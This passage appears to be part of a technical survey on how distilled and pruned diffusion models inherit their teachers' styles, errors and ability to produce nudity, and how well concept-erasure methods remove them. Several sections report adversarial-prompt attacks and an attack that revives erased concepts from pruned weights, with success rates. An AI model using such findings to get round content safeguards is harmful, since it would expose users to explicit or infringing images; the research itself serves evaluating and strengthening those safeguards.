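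To get round this limit, Kim, Park and colleagues paired noisy images with prompts drawn at random from a much larger collection of text. The student still had to match the teacher's prediction for each pair. The researchers trained two students on data without any animal images, one with ordinary pairs and one with random prompts. Only the student trained with random prompts could draw animals. Using random prompts less often at intermediate noise levels, where image and prompt need to agree, gave better results than using them every time.

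This method was meant to reduce the data needed for training, so its inventors present the result as a benefit. It is a problem for a developer who wants to keep something out. Removing every Van Gogh from the images does little if prompts naming him remain, because the teacher's outputs for those prompts take the place of the missing pictures. If both the images and the prompts are free of him, output matching can pass on his style only through indirect traces, such as captions about other paintings.

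### A two-number illustration

A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how much such traces can carry. A network has two weights, one for content and one for style. It multiplies each weight by the matching part of its input and adds the results. The teacher's weights are $(1,1)$, so for the input $(1,1)$, which represents a request for both content and style, it returns 2. A student with the same content weight but a style weight of 0 returns 1 for that input.

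The filtered inputs contain full content and only a trace of style, $(1,+0.1)$ and $(1,-0.1)$ in equal parts. The teacher returns 1.1 and 0.9 for them. With $a$ and $b$ for the student's content and style weights, half the squared error, averaged over the two inputs, is

$$\tfrac12\big[(a-1)^2+0.01\,(b-1)^2\big]$$

because the cross terms cancel. The factor 0.01 is the trace squared. Full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 multiplies the content gap $a-1$ by $1-0.5=0.5$ at every step, and the style gap $b-1$ by $1-0.5\times0.01=0.995$. Content is in place almost at once, while the style gap closes by half a per cent per step. A student that starts at zero has copied $1-0.995^{100}\approx39$ per cent of the style after 100 steps and 92 per cent after 500. If the inputs are both $(1,0)$, with no trace of style, the gradient for $b$ is zero and the student copies none of it, as with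 the missing digit.

A student that starts as a copy of the teacher has all the style from the outset, and imitation gives it no reason to change. A loss on clean data can remove the style, if its targets correspond to a style weight of 0. Suppose the student minimises that loss plus $k$ times the distillation loss. The gradient for style is then $0.01\,[\,b+k(b-1)\,]$, which is zero at

$$b=\frac{k}{1+k}$$

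With $k=1$, the student settles at half the teacher's style wherever it starts. With $k=9$, it would settle at 90 per cent, though a $k$ that large needs a smaller step size. The table shows what share of the teacher's style the student has, using the step size of 0.5 throughout.

| Starting weights | Training | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Imitation, traces in the inputs | 39% | 92% |
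| Zero | Imitation, no traces | 0% | 0% |
| Copied | Imitation, with or without traces | 100% | 100% |
| Copied | Clean data only, traces in the inputs | 61% | 8% |
| Copied | Clean data only, no traces | 100% | 100% |
| Copied | Clean data and imitation equally, traces in the inputs | 68% | 50% |

The case in the fifth row is a problem for anyone who relies on filtering. Training changes only the weights that affect its loss, so the more thoroughly a filter removes a style, the less training tends to change the copied weights that carry it.

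The model leaves out most of what makes a diffusion model hard to train. It gives content and style separate weights. In a real network they share many weights, so learning content can strengthen or damage a style even when no input contains that style. The model's student can match its teacher exactly, but a pruned student may be unable to, or may have lost part of the style when the developer removed blocks. The model also has no noise levels, feature-matching loss, repeated sampling or guidance. Guidance exaggerates the effect of a prompt, so half the style weight may not produce half as strong a style in the picture. Common optimisers also rescale the gradient for each weight, which can greatly speed up learning in a slow direction. For these reasons, the model's percentages can't be used to predict results for Stable Diffusion.

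### Evidence that outputs carry a teacher's faults

An experiment can show what passes through outputs alone only if the student never receives the teacher's trained weights. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) met this condition in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, which covers 4,189 image classifiers, sound classifiers and small language models. In their main experiments, the student had the teacher's architecture and started from the same random weights the teacher had started from. The student's loss weighted the correct labels by $1-\alpha$ and the teacher's probabilities by $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

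Two networks trained on the same data will agree on many inputs without any distillation, so Mason-Williams and colleagues compared the distilled students with two controls. One started from the same weights and trained without a teacher, on the data in a different order. The other went through the same distillation procedure with an uninformative teacher that gave every class the same probability. The researchers counted knowledge as transferred only if the distilled student resembled its teacher significantly more than both controls did, on most of their similarity measures. They then split the test inputs into those the teacher got right and those it got wrong, and calculated how much distillation had raised agreement on each group.

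The student's agreement with the teacher rose mostly where the teacher was wrong. For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the increase over the best control reached about 10 percentage points on the teacher's errors and just over 2 on its correct answers. A student with half the teacher's internal width showed the same pattern, with an increase of at most 6.3 points on errors, against 1.9 on correct answers. When the experimenters raised the student's width from 10 to 100 per cent of the teacher's, agreement on correct answers grew about 2.4-fold and agreement on errors more than fivefold. Matching feature maps instead of outputs didn't avoid the problem, because the layer that transferred more overall also transferred more errors.

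In many of the vision experiments, though, very little transferred. On a set of small photographs, agreement with the teacher's errors rose by about 0.2 points when the teacher had fitted its training labels almost perfectly. It rose by about 12 points when the teacher had trained on distorted images, which left it with a much higher training loss. The meaningless teacher often produced the most accurate students. In the distorted-image experiment, they reached 65.7 per cent, against 64.4 for the best students distilled from the real teacher. Part of the benefit of distillation evidently comes just from softening the labels. In the Shakespeare experiment, however, the real teacher produced the most accurate students.

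A planted fault gives the most direct evidence. The experimenters changed every "the" to "tha" in a teacher's training text, then counted how its students completed "th". The figures are averages over ten students, for the first of three teachers:

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Student, $\alpha=0.1$ | 106 | 676 |
| Student, $\alpha=0.5$ | 199 | 583 |
| Student, $\alpha=0.9$ | 436 | 344 |
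| Control without a teacher | 106 | 665 |
| Control with a meaningless teacher, $\alpha=0.9$ | 127 | 826 |

The students trained at the lowest weight were no different from the control without a teacher, while those trained at the highest had acquired the fault almost fully. The meaningless teacher had no such effect, so the fault must have come from the altered teacher's probabilities.

The loss explains why. For a wrong class to which the student gives probability $p_S$ and the teacher $p_T$, the gradient with respect to the student's score for that class is

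$$(1-\alpha)\,p_S+\alpha\,(p_S-p_T)=p_S-\alpha\,p_T$$

The student's probability for a wrong answer settles at $p_S=\alpha p_T$. If the teacher gives that answer a probability of 0.5, a student with $\alpha=0.9$ settles at 0.45. This is the same balance point as in the two-number model, with $\alpha$ in place of $k/(1+k)$. Where the teacher agrees with the labels, its part of the loss adds nothing to what the student learns from them.

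Mason-Williams and colleagues write that errors transfer "disproportionately". Their controls had learned from the same labels and would already agree with the teacher on most inputs it got right, so agreement had more room to increase on the teacher's mistakes. This may explain some of the asymmetry, even if the training itself doesn't favour errors. The planted fault doesn't depend on that comparison and is better evidence that a specific behaviour can pass through outputs.

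The teacher learned Van Gogh's style correctly from its data, so the style resembles an error only when judged against the filtered data, which give the student no reason to paint that way. As with an ordinary error, the teacher's output differs from what the student's data would teach, and the distillation loss pulls the student towards the teacher. But the study tested no diffusion models, and its explanation covers class probabilities, not noise predictions. By its own account, it also measures only agreement in outputs and could miss the reuse of internal features.

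### Evidence that copied weights keep their concepts

Copied weights can keep a network working before any retraining. When Kim, Song and colleagues removed the entire middle stage of Stable Diffusion's network, which held 11 per cent of the model's parameters, the images looked nearly as good as before. They removed more to make their finished students, which they retrained on 0.22 million captioned images. The original models had trained on more than 2,000 million. The smaller set could hardly have taught the students everything they can draw, so most of their range probably came from the teacher. It could have come through the copied weights or the matched outputs, because these students had both. The same is true of the pruned students that still paint in styles missing from their retraining images. Experiments on language models separate the two routes better, by comparing students that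 start with copied weights to students that start with random ones.

Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, trained small add-ons for SDXL and attached them, unchanged, to four of its few-step students. The add-ons were LoRA corrections to the model's weight matrices. Some were Concept Sliders, which make an attribute such as a person's age stronger or weaker, and others taught the model a particular style from examples. The students, each made with a different distillation method, were DMD2, trained to match the distribution of the teacher's images; LCM, trained with a form of consistency training; Turbo, from Adversarial Diffusion Distillation; and Lightning, from Lin and colleagues.

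For each add-on, Gandikota and Bau report the percentage by which the CLIP score changed between the original image and the edited one. A higher number means a stronger effect:

| Model with the add-on | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour style | Crayon style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL itself | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 |
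| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 |

The average over the six is 29.0 for SDXL and between 25.3 and 29.8 for the students. Individual values vary more, and the smile slider is more than twice as strong on Turbo as on Lightning. In sample images, add-ons trained on a student also worked on SDXL. The exception was LCM, on which Gandikota and Bau had trouble training any add-ons.

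The result points to copied weights because two networks can give identical outputs and still have their neurons in a different order, or divide the work among layers differently. A matrix fitted to one would then act as noise in the other. If the age slider works on Turbo, the numbers it changes must still have roughly the same function there as in SDXL, so distillation has evidently changed the weights without rearranging them. Lin and colleagues argued that Turbo and LCM change the model's behaviour so much that existing LoRA add-ons fit them less well than Lightning. The averages in the table don't support this for Turbo, which scores 29.8 against Lightning's 28.9, though a CLIP score can miss damage to the rest of the picture.

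Lin and colleagues also trained the speed-up as a LoRA correction and attached it to cartoon, anime and photorealistic models that other people had made from SDXL. The models became faster and, judging by sample images rather than a style score, largely kept their styles and layouts. A correction for speed can apparently preserve a model's style even when that style was never part of the distillation.

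These results don't prove that every attribute of SDXL survives in its students. An add-on trained on examples of crayon drawing could restore that style to a student that had lost it, so the table measures whether the student still responds to the add-on, not whether it could already draw in crayon. The test also covered only six attributes, which didn't include a named painter's style or explicit content. Gandikota and Bau didn't report results for a network with SDXL's architecture but separately trained weights, which would be a useful control because the add-ons should fail on it. All four students also kept SDXL's full architecture, whereas a pruned student may lack some of the matrices that an add-on needs.

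A distilled model can also keep a concept but produce less varied images of it. Gandikota and Bau generated 100 images per prompt and measured how much they differed. Over five prompts, the average difference fell from 0.337 for SDXL to 0.264 for the distilled model, and for "Van Gogh art" it fell from 0.337 to 0.305. They traced the loss of variety to the first sampling step, in which the distilled model fixes the layout of the picture. SDXL takes about 30 per cent of its steps to do the same. When SDXL performed only the first step and the distilled model the rest, the average rose to 0.350. The distilled model could therefore still complete a wide range of pictures when SDXL set the layout, so a narrow range of outputs is poor evidence that it has lost the content missing from them.

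## Artistic styles and nudity in a pruned student

Shirkavand and colleagues conducted the main study of what a pruned diffusion model inherits. After retraining on photographs, their student still generated images in the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. Inheritance is harder to show for nudity, because the student generated less of it than its teacher even before anyone tried to erase it. All but one of the experiments used an unedited teacher, so the study mostly concerns erasure during or after distillation.

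### Pruning and retraining

APTP, the pruning method, fits the size of the network to the prompt. A frozen sentence encoder turns the prompt into a vector, and a second network uses this vector to estimate the architecture the prompt needs. A router then matches the estimate to one of several architecture codes. Each code defines an expert, a sub-network of the original model. The router could send every prompt to the same expert, so during pruning APTP solves an optimal-transport problem that spreads the prompts evenly over the codes.

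Shirkavand and colleagues pruned Stable Diffusion 2.1 in this way and took two of the experts. One uses 80 per cent and the other 55 per cent of the original's multiply-accumulate operations, a standard measure of how much arithmetic a network does. They tested only the larger expert for style and nudity, treating it as an ordinary pruned model with one fixed architecture.

Retraining took 20,000 steps, each using 64 image-caption pairs. MS-COCO supplied about 500,000 pairs, so the student went through the collection roughly two and a half times. The loss was the three-part sum described earlier, with a weight of 1 on denoising, 2 on output matching and 0.1 on feature matching. Together, the first two losses pull each of the student's predictions towards a weighted average of the true noise (one third) and the teacher's prediction (two thirds).

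### What distillation and copied weights contribute to quality

Other researchers had used distillation to repair pruned diffusion models, but Shirkavand and colleagues knew of no one who had measured how much it speeds up the repair. They retrained both experts with and without the distillation losses and tracked FID on COCO. At both sizes, distillation made FID fall faster and reach a lower value.

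They then tested whether distillation makes the copied weights unnecessary. An earlier pruning study, SPDM, had found that a pruned network does better than a network of the same shape with random initial weights, but that study used only the denoising loss for retraining. Even with distillation, the student with copied weights improved much faster than the one with random weights.

Language models show a similar pattern. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes an attempt to make a small model specialised in Python documents. Pruning and retraining Llama-3.2-1B was much more efficient than training a new model from scratch, and more efficient than distilling one from the outputs of the larger Llama-3.2-8B. Developers therefore have a practical reason to copy the teacher's weights and, with diffusion models, to train the student to match the teacher's outputs as well.

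### Three painters' styles

On the 150 painting prompts, the student's average CLIP similarity was 34.34, almost the same as the 34.44 of its teacher, Stable Diffusion 2.1. The student lost much more on ordinary COCO captions, where its CLIP similarity was 29.44 against the teacher's 31.60, and its FID was worse, at 22.19 against 15.11. The student had just trained on everyday scenes like these. If it had learned its painting from those retraining images, one would expect it to lose more on the paintings than on the everyday scenes.

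CSD, the style measure, shows the same pattern. With the student's images as the reference, the teacher's images scored 87.91, while those from students that had undergone erasure scored between 39.04 and 65.09 on the same prompts. The sample images are consistent with these scores and also cover other styles, including Hokusai's, Vermeer's, fauvism and watercolour.

This is good evidence that the student inherited the styles. Shirkavand and colleagues also claim that unwanted concepts persist "especially when distillation is used", but they don't measure this, since they report only FID scores for their runs without distillation. The sample images don't allow the comparison either, because they show the teacher, a distilled student and students after erasure, but no student retrained on the denoising loss alone.

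The claim is plausible, since two thirds of the student's target came from the teacher. But the copied weights may have been enough to preserve the styles. Photographs of everyday scenes contain few traces of Van Gogh, so retraining on them may not change the copied style, as in the two-number model. Style scores for the 55 per cent expert would also have been useful, because the larger expert's scores don't show whether the styles survive heavier pruning.

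### Why erasing after distillation may be a poor order

A developer with such a student could apply an existing erasure method to it. Shirkavand and colleagues call this the two-stage approach and argue that its stages work against each other. Retraining brings the student to weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the retraining loss. Erasure then moves the student from $\hat\theta$ to other weights, $\theta'$, without keeping the retraining loss low, so image quality falls. Retraining again can restore the quality but may undo some of the erasure, so the developer might have to alternate between the two stages several times. The weights that are best for image quality may also be a bad starting point for erasure.

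The data support the argument about quality: all three erasure methods tested on the finished student raised its FID, from 22.19 to between 26.63 and 30.38. The argument about the starting point is harder to check because it depends on a comparison with the paper's own method, which differs from the two-stage approach in more than where erasure begins.

### The bilevel method

Their alternative is bilevel optimisation, in which one minimisation problem serves as a constraint on another. Write $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for the retraining loss, including both distillation terms, and $U(\theta)$ for the erasure loss, which compares the original model's response to the anchor prompt with the student's response to the unwanted concept. The problem is then

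$$\min_\theta\;U(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_\vartheta\,\mathcal{L}(\vartheta)$$

Among all the students that have recovered as well as possible, the method should pick the one with the least of the unwanted concept.

This works only if more than one student minimizes the retraining loss. In the two-number model with no trace of style in the inputs, the retraining loss is the same for every style weight, so the erasure loss can set that weight to zero without raising it. When the inputs carry traces of style and imitation counts double, the retraining loss has a single minimum, at two thirds of the teacher's style, which leaves no other student to select. A large network probably has many solutions of nearly equal quality, but the output-matching loss is still lower for those that keep the teacher's style wherever the inputs bring it out.

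Solving the constrained problem directly would require second derivatives, which are too expensive for a network of this size. Shirkavand and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\;U(\theta)+\lambda\Big(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\inf_\vartheta\mathcal{L}(\vartheta)\Big)$$

The bracket measures how far the student's retraining loss lies above the lowest value that any weights could reach. A larger $\lambda$ makes quality count for more and brings the solution closer to that of the original problem. They set it to 100. Since the lowest value is unknown, a set of weights $\vartheta$ has to approximate it through ordinary retraining. This gives the function

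$$G_\lambda(\theta,\vartheta)=U(\theta)+\lambda\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}(\vartheta)\big)$$

which the method minimises over $\theta$ and maximises over $\vartheta$. Maximising over $\vartheta$ only means making $\mathcal{L}(\vartheta)$ small. The training loop is short:

1. Take 20 lower steps, each an ordinary retraining step on $\vartheta$ with a batch of COCO images and the unpruned teacher.
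2. Take one upper step, which changes $\theta$ along the negative gradient of $G_\lambda$.
3. Repeat until the two kinds of step add up to 20,000.

That makes about 950 upper steps. The ESD baseline had 1,000 erasure steps in addition to 20,000 steps of retraining, so the bilevel student did not receive more training. For the upper step, the researchers used ESD's negative guidance instead of an anchor prompt, though they could have used any other erasure loss.

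The formula for $G_\lambda$ raises a question about how the method works. Its gradient with respect to the student's weights is

$$\nabla_\theta G_\lambda=\nabla U(\theta)+\lambda\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

The term with $\vartheta$ no longer appears. If $\vartheta$ is a separate copy, the 20 lower steps have no effect on the student, and the method amounts to about 950 steps on a weighted sum of two losses. If $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ are the same weights, the student alternates between retraining and erasure. Shirkavand and colleagues allow for both readings. They also describe each upper step as identical to an ESD step and don't count the teacher among the resources it needs, although the full gradient would need the teacher for $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. Alternation on shared weights fits this description better.

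If so, the benefit probably comes from repairing the damage as it occurs. Each erasure step slightly weakens the student's ability to draw ordinary scenes, and the next 20 steps restore it using images with almost none of the erased style. Adding the two losses together, or retraining the two-stage students further, might work just as well. The study tests neither, so it supports mixing erasure with retraining more than it supports the bilevel formulation.

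### Erasing the three styles

For the two-stage comparison, Shirkavand and colleagues applied three existing methods to the finished student: the cross-attention version of ESD, UCE with "art" replacing the painters' names, and ConceptPrune. In the table, lower is better for CLIP and CSD on the painting prompts and for FID. Higher is better for the CP score and for CLIP on COCO.

| Model | Painting CLIP | CP | CSD | COCO FID | COCO CLIP |
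|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled student | 34.34 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 22.19 | 29.44 |
| Student, then ESD | 30.78 | 84.0 | 61.45 | 30.38 | 29.02 |
| Student, then UCE | 30.48 | 82.66 | 65.09 | 26.63 | 29.28 |
| Student, then ConceptPrune | 29.96 | 91.3 | 53.19 | 27.86 | 28.94 |
| Bilevel | 26.28 | 97.6 | 39.04 | 22.24 | 29.19 |

The bilevel student scores best on every measure of erasure, and its FID is almost the same as before erasure. ESD is the most useful comparison because it uses the same kind of erasure step. Mixing that step into retraining lowered CSD from 61.45 to 39.04 and avoided an eight-point rise in FID.

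However, the bilevel method has the best FID on COCO. Its student trains on COCO images throughout the erasure, while the other three methods don't use them, so part of its advantage may come from a closer fit to that dataset. CLIP similarity on COCO varies much less between methods, and UCE scores slightly higher than the others.

Neither COCO score measures whether the student keeps the styles of painters the developer wanted to preserve. The evidence for that consists of sample images. In one pair, the bilevel student no longer reproduces Monet's style but still produces Mary Cassatt's impressionism. In other samples it keeps Hokusai's wave, a fauvist landscape and a photograph in the manner of Nobuyoshi Araki, some of which the two-stage methods visibly alter. CSD scores for a few dozen painters outside the erased three would have tested preservation properly, which is especially important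 because an erasure this strong is more likely to spread to neighbouring styles.

Shirkavand and colleagues also use sample images to argue that the two-stage methods leave traces of the erased painter. The prompt "The Weaver by Vincent van Gogh" doesn't give the weaver's sex, but after two-stage erasure the students still drew a woman, as in the painting the researchers had in mind. They take this as a remnant of Van Gogh's picture. The model could just as well draw weavers as women by default, and images for "The Weaver" without the painter's name would have settled the matter. Even if they are right, the students retained part of one composition rather than a style.

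All the style tests used ordinary prompts that name the painter. The study includes no adversarial prompts or relearning tests for styles, so its claim that the bilevel method removes styles completely applies only to normal use.

### Nudity before and after erasure

To measure nudity, Shirkavand and colleagues generated images from the I2P prompts and counted explicit content with NudeNet. Even without any erasure, the distilled student produced less of it than Stable Diffusion 2.1. They note that earlier work also found that pruned models do well on this test.

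Several things could explain why nudity declined and the painters' styles did not. The painting prompts rely mostly on a famous name, whereas many I2P prompts don't ask for nudity, so whether nudity appears depends on how the model draws people by default. Retraining on photographs of everyday life could change that default without reducing the model's ability to generate nudity, or pruning may have removed some of that ability. The student's images are also worse than the teacher's, which may make bodies harder for the detector to recognise.

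Results on two sets of adversarial prompts, Ring-A-Bell and MMA, help to decide between these explanations. The study reports how much each erasure method reduced the number of explicit images relative to the distilled student, so that student must have produced some. All four Ring-A-Bell percentages match whole-number counts out of 88, so the student probably produced 88 explicit images on that set. It had evidently kept the ability to draw nudity, even if it did so less often on I2P. How it got this ability is unclear because the study reports no such count for the teacher or for a student trained without distillation.

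On I2P, the bilevel method reduced explicit content about as much as the two-stage methods did. The table below gives the results for adversarial prompts. Higher is better in the MMA and Ring-A-Bell columns. Lower is better for attack success rate, which comes from another set of adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn, an erasure method that trains the model against adversarial prompts, has a result only for attack success rate.

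| Order and method | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | Attack success | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distil, then ESD | 93.70 | 77.27 | 62.7 | 32.47 |
| Distil, then UCE | 88.57 | 76.14 | 67.6 | 41.55 |
| Distil, then ConceptPrune | 94.12 | 97.72 | 54.9 | 29.56 |
| Distil, then AdvUnlearn | – | – | 36.6 | 36.17 |
| ESD on the teacher, then distil | – | – | 59.8 | 39.11 |
| Bilevel with ESD | 91.60 | 94.32 | 57.0 | 26.80 |
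| Bilevel with AdvUnlearn | – | – | 32.4 | 26.91 |

With ESD as its erasure step, the bilevel method does better than two-stage ESD on Ring-A-Bell and slightly worse on MMA. ConceptPrune beats the bilevel method on all three attacks, but only narrowly on Ring-A-Bell. If the total there was 88, ConceptPrune left two explicit images and the bilevel method left five, compared with 20 for ESD and 21 for UCE.

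The erasure method affects resistance to attack more than the choice between the two-stage approach and the single-stage bilevel method. Replacing ESD with AdvUnlearn in the two-stage approach lowered the attack success rate from 62.7 to 36.6 per cent. Switching from two stages to the bilevel method lowered it by only about six points with ESD and four with AdvUnlearn. The bilevel method's clearer advantage is image quality, where it reduced FID from 32.47 to 26.80 with ESD and from 36.17 to 26.91 with AdvUnlearn. These scores are still worse than the distilled student's FID of 22.19 before nudity was erased.

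In one row of the table, Shirkavand and colleagues reversed the usual order by erasing nudity from the full-size teacher with ESD before pruning and distilling it. The attack success rate was 59.8 per cent, compared with 62.7 per cent when ESD came last. These rates are consistent with a test set of 142 prompts, on which the two orders would differ by four prompts, too few to rank them. Editing the teacher first gave a clearly worse FID, at 39.11 against 32.47. The researchers think this happened because ESD had already lowered the teacher's quality, so the student learned from a worse model.

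This experiment provides little evidence on whether an edit to the teacher carries over to the student. It includes no attack success rate for the unerased student, so neither order has a baseline. It also includes no unsafe rate on ordinary prompts, and it covers only one concept and one erasure method.

### Later work on compressed models

Shirkavand and colleagues presented their study at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2025. Later research on erasure appears to have given little attention to students pruned for size. In its overview, *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) lists newer directions such as erasing concepts one after another, intervening only during generation, and adapting erasure to flow-matching and autoregressive image models. The overview treats pruning as a way to erase a concept, as in ConceptPrune, rather than to make the model smaller.

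*Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) reports that the positions of the zeroed weights reveal enough about a concept erased by pruning for an attacker to revive it without data or retraining. ConceptPrune's good results on adversarial prompts don't show that it resists this kind of attack, which works on the weights.

Work on distilled image models has turned to few-step students, the subject of *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) tests Van Gogh's style in SDXL-Turbo, one of the few-step students discussed earlier. It measures CLIP accuracy, normally the share of images in which CLIP recognises the concept. Without erasure, accuracy was 89.28 per cent for one-step images and 96.56 per cent for four-step images. ESD left both almost unchanged, at 88.72 and 96.96 per cent, while UCE lowered them to 60.80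 and 72.96 per cent. The style is therefore present in a second kind of distilled student, and ESD, which weakened it in the pruned student, did not weaken it here.

Compression can also come after erasure, since developers often quantise a finished model by storing its weights with fewer bits. *RAZOR* (2026) reports that unlearning results for CLIP became worse with 8-bit weights and worse still with 4-bit weights. This may not hold for a diffusion student, because CLIP is not an image generator, but a developer who erases a concept and then quantises the student would need to repeat the safety tests on the quantised version.

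## Explicit content in few-step students

Few-step students can produce more nudity than their teachers, although the pruned student produced less than its teacher on ordinary prompts. Ziv and Sharif compared two few-step students with their teachers on 1,000 explicit prompts, and both students had a clearly higher unsafe rate. If the students had only inherited this behavior, their rates should roughly match their teachers', so the excess needs a separate explanation.

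### Two teachers and their students

One pair consists of SD3.5 Large and SD3.5 Turbo, its publicly released few-step version. The other consists of FLUX Dev and FLUX SCFM, which Ziv and Sharif distilled themselves. Each model generated five images per prompt at its recommended settings. The last four columns give the share of images that each detector flagged, and the share of prompts with at least one flagged image among the five:

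| Model | Steps | Guidance | NudeNet, images | NudeNet, prompts | SD-Checker, images | SD-Checker, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 28 | 3.5 | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% |
| SD3.5 Turbo (student) | 4 | built in | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| FLUX Dev (teacher) | 50 | 3.5 | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 4 | 5 | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 90.2% |

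Chance is unlikely to explain the NudeNet differences of 8.0 and 7.2 points. Even if the five images for a prompt were always all safe or all unsafe, leaving only 1,000 independent observations per model, the standard error of each difference would be about 2 points. Turbo's images were also more extreme. Ziv and Sharif measured severity by an image's highest similarity to any of SD-Checker's unsafe concepts, and Turbo produced 77 per cent of the images from the SD3.5 pair that scored above 0.25.

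FLUX SCFM provides good evidence of inheritance. It was trained on only about 160,000 images, filtered to remove those likely to be explicit. The few explicit images that may have slipped through could hardly have taught the model to produce nudity in a third of its pictures, especially since SCFM uses images only to make noisy inputs and takes its targets from the teacher and the student itself. The ability must have come from FLUX Dev. It could have come through FLUX Dev's weights, which stayed frozen underneath the LoRA correction, or through its outputs, which served as targets. Ziv and Sharif took Turbo as released and give no comparable information about its training images.

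FLUX Schnell's teacher is undisclosed and may not be FLUX Dev, so we can't tell whether distillation raised or lowered the rate of flagged images. NudeNet flagged 23.5 per cent of Schnell's images, a slightly lower rate than FLUX Dev's, which would break the pattern if FLUX Dev were the teacher. Ziv and Sharif were right to leave Schnell out, but that leaves only two teacher-student pairs.

The two pairs also differ on violence. On a set of violent prompts, the Q16 detector flagged 54.6 per cent of FLUX Dev's images and 59.7 per cent of those from its student, FLUX SCFM, but 62.3 per cent of SD3.5 Large's and 56.4 per cent of those from its student, Turbo. Ziv and Sharif report these figures in separate tables and don't comment on the decrease. Their general claim that few-step students are often less safe than their teachers therefore rests mainly on the nudity results.

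### Steps and guidance

The students have different weights from their teachers and also take fewer steps, so Ziv and Sharif tested whether the number of steps matters on its own. They ran both teachers at 16 steps, a low setting that still gave coherent images. FLUX Dev's NudeNet rate rose from 25.6 to 28.1 per cent, and SD3.5 Large's rose from 24.3 to 24.9 per cent. Most other scores also rose, but the share of prompts for which SD-Checker flagged an image from FLUX Dev fell from 85.7 to 84.2 per cent.

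Edited teachers showed the same effect. After EraseAnything was applied to FLUX Dev to remove nudity, the model's nudity rate was 8.2 per cent at 50 steps and 10.0 per cent at 16. A developer who tests an edited model only at its default step count can therefore underestimate how much explicit content users will get when they run it with fewer steps.

Ziv and Sharif also generated 200 images per setting for one suggestive prompt, reusing the same starting noise, and measured the images' CLIP similarity to "nudity". Similarity rose from 0.239 at 50 steps to 0.261 at 8 for FLUX Dev, and from 0.231 at 8 steps to 0.248 at one for Turbo. Turbo's weights did not change, so the number of steps must have caused its increase, at least for this prompt.

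It is harder to say how much of the gap between teacher and student comes from the number of steps, because the two can't be compared at an equal number. The students take only four steps, and the teachers can't produce usable images in four. Reducing the teachers to 16 steps accounts for about a third of the gap in the FLUX pair (2.5 of 7.2 points) and less than a tenth in the SD3.5 pair.

The models also ran at different guidance scales, 5 for FLUX SCFM, which is within its recommended range, and 3.5 for FLUX Dev. A higher scale exaggerates the prompt, and these prompts ask for explicit images. Ziv and Sharif's measurements suggest that this matters. They measured the length of the difference between each model's predictions with the prompt "nudity" and without a prompt. At a scale of 1, the lengths were almost equal, at 17.8 for FLUX Dev and 18.6 for FLUX SCFM. At the scales used for the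 safety comparison, they were 64.1 and 90.2. Running FLUX SCFM at 3.5, or FLUX Dev at 5, would have shown how much of the excess disappears at equal guidance. This test isn't possible for the SD3.5 pair, because nobody outside the developer knows which guidance scale went into Turbo's weights.

The comparison is therefore strong evidence that few-step students keep their teacher's ability to draw nudity and that, at their usual settings, they produce it more often. It is much weaker evidence that distillation itself causes the increase. This distinction matters little to users, who get the few steps and strong guidance together with the weights, but it matters to developers, who could change the guidance scale of a model like FLUX SCFM without retraining it.

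### Other measurements of few-step students

Other studies don't find a general rise. *Score Forgetting Distillation* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) tested a one-step student of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, the milder set of risky prompts. The student produced a smaller share of inappropriate images than its teacher (26.9 per cent against 28.5), but its score on a worst-case measure was slightly higher (88.1 against 86.6). Ziv and Sharif give I2P results only for their student models, so it isn't clear whether the studies differ because of the prompts or the models.

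In *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a one-step student generates each class of object in its teacher's training data. Their models were unconditional, so neither prompts nor guidance could affect the result. A score-based teacher trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, drew an automobile in 11.1 per cent of its images and a truck in 10.0 per cent. Its student drew them in 10.1 and 10.7 per cent. With a flow-matching teacher, the rate fell from 12.5 per cent in the teacher to 7.6 per cent in the student for automobiles, and from 11.2 to 8.8 per cent for trucks. Plain distillation passed on the classes but did not amplify them. This is consistent with guidance being part of the cause in the larger models, though results for vehicles in tiny images may not carry over to nudity in FLUX.

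Social bias gives some independent support for amplification. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, tested SDXL and three of its few-step students on prompts such as "a nurse", which leave sex, age and race open. They compared the mix of people in the images with population or employment statistics. With $p$ for the generated proportions and $q$ for the real ones, the score for one prompt and attribute is

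$$S=\frac12\left(\frac{p\cdot q}{\|p\|\,\|q\|}+1\right)$$

and a higher score means less bias. On a scale of 100, SDXL scored 89.3, Turbo 87.8, LCM 86.9 and Lightning 85.8. Proportions are never negative, so the score can't fall below 50 and the differences look smaller than they are. The average cosines behind these scores are about 0.79, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.72.

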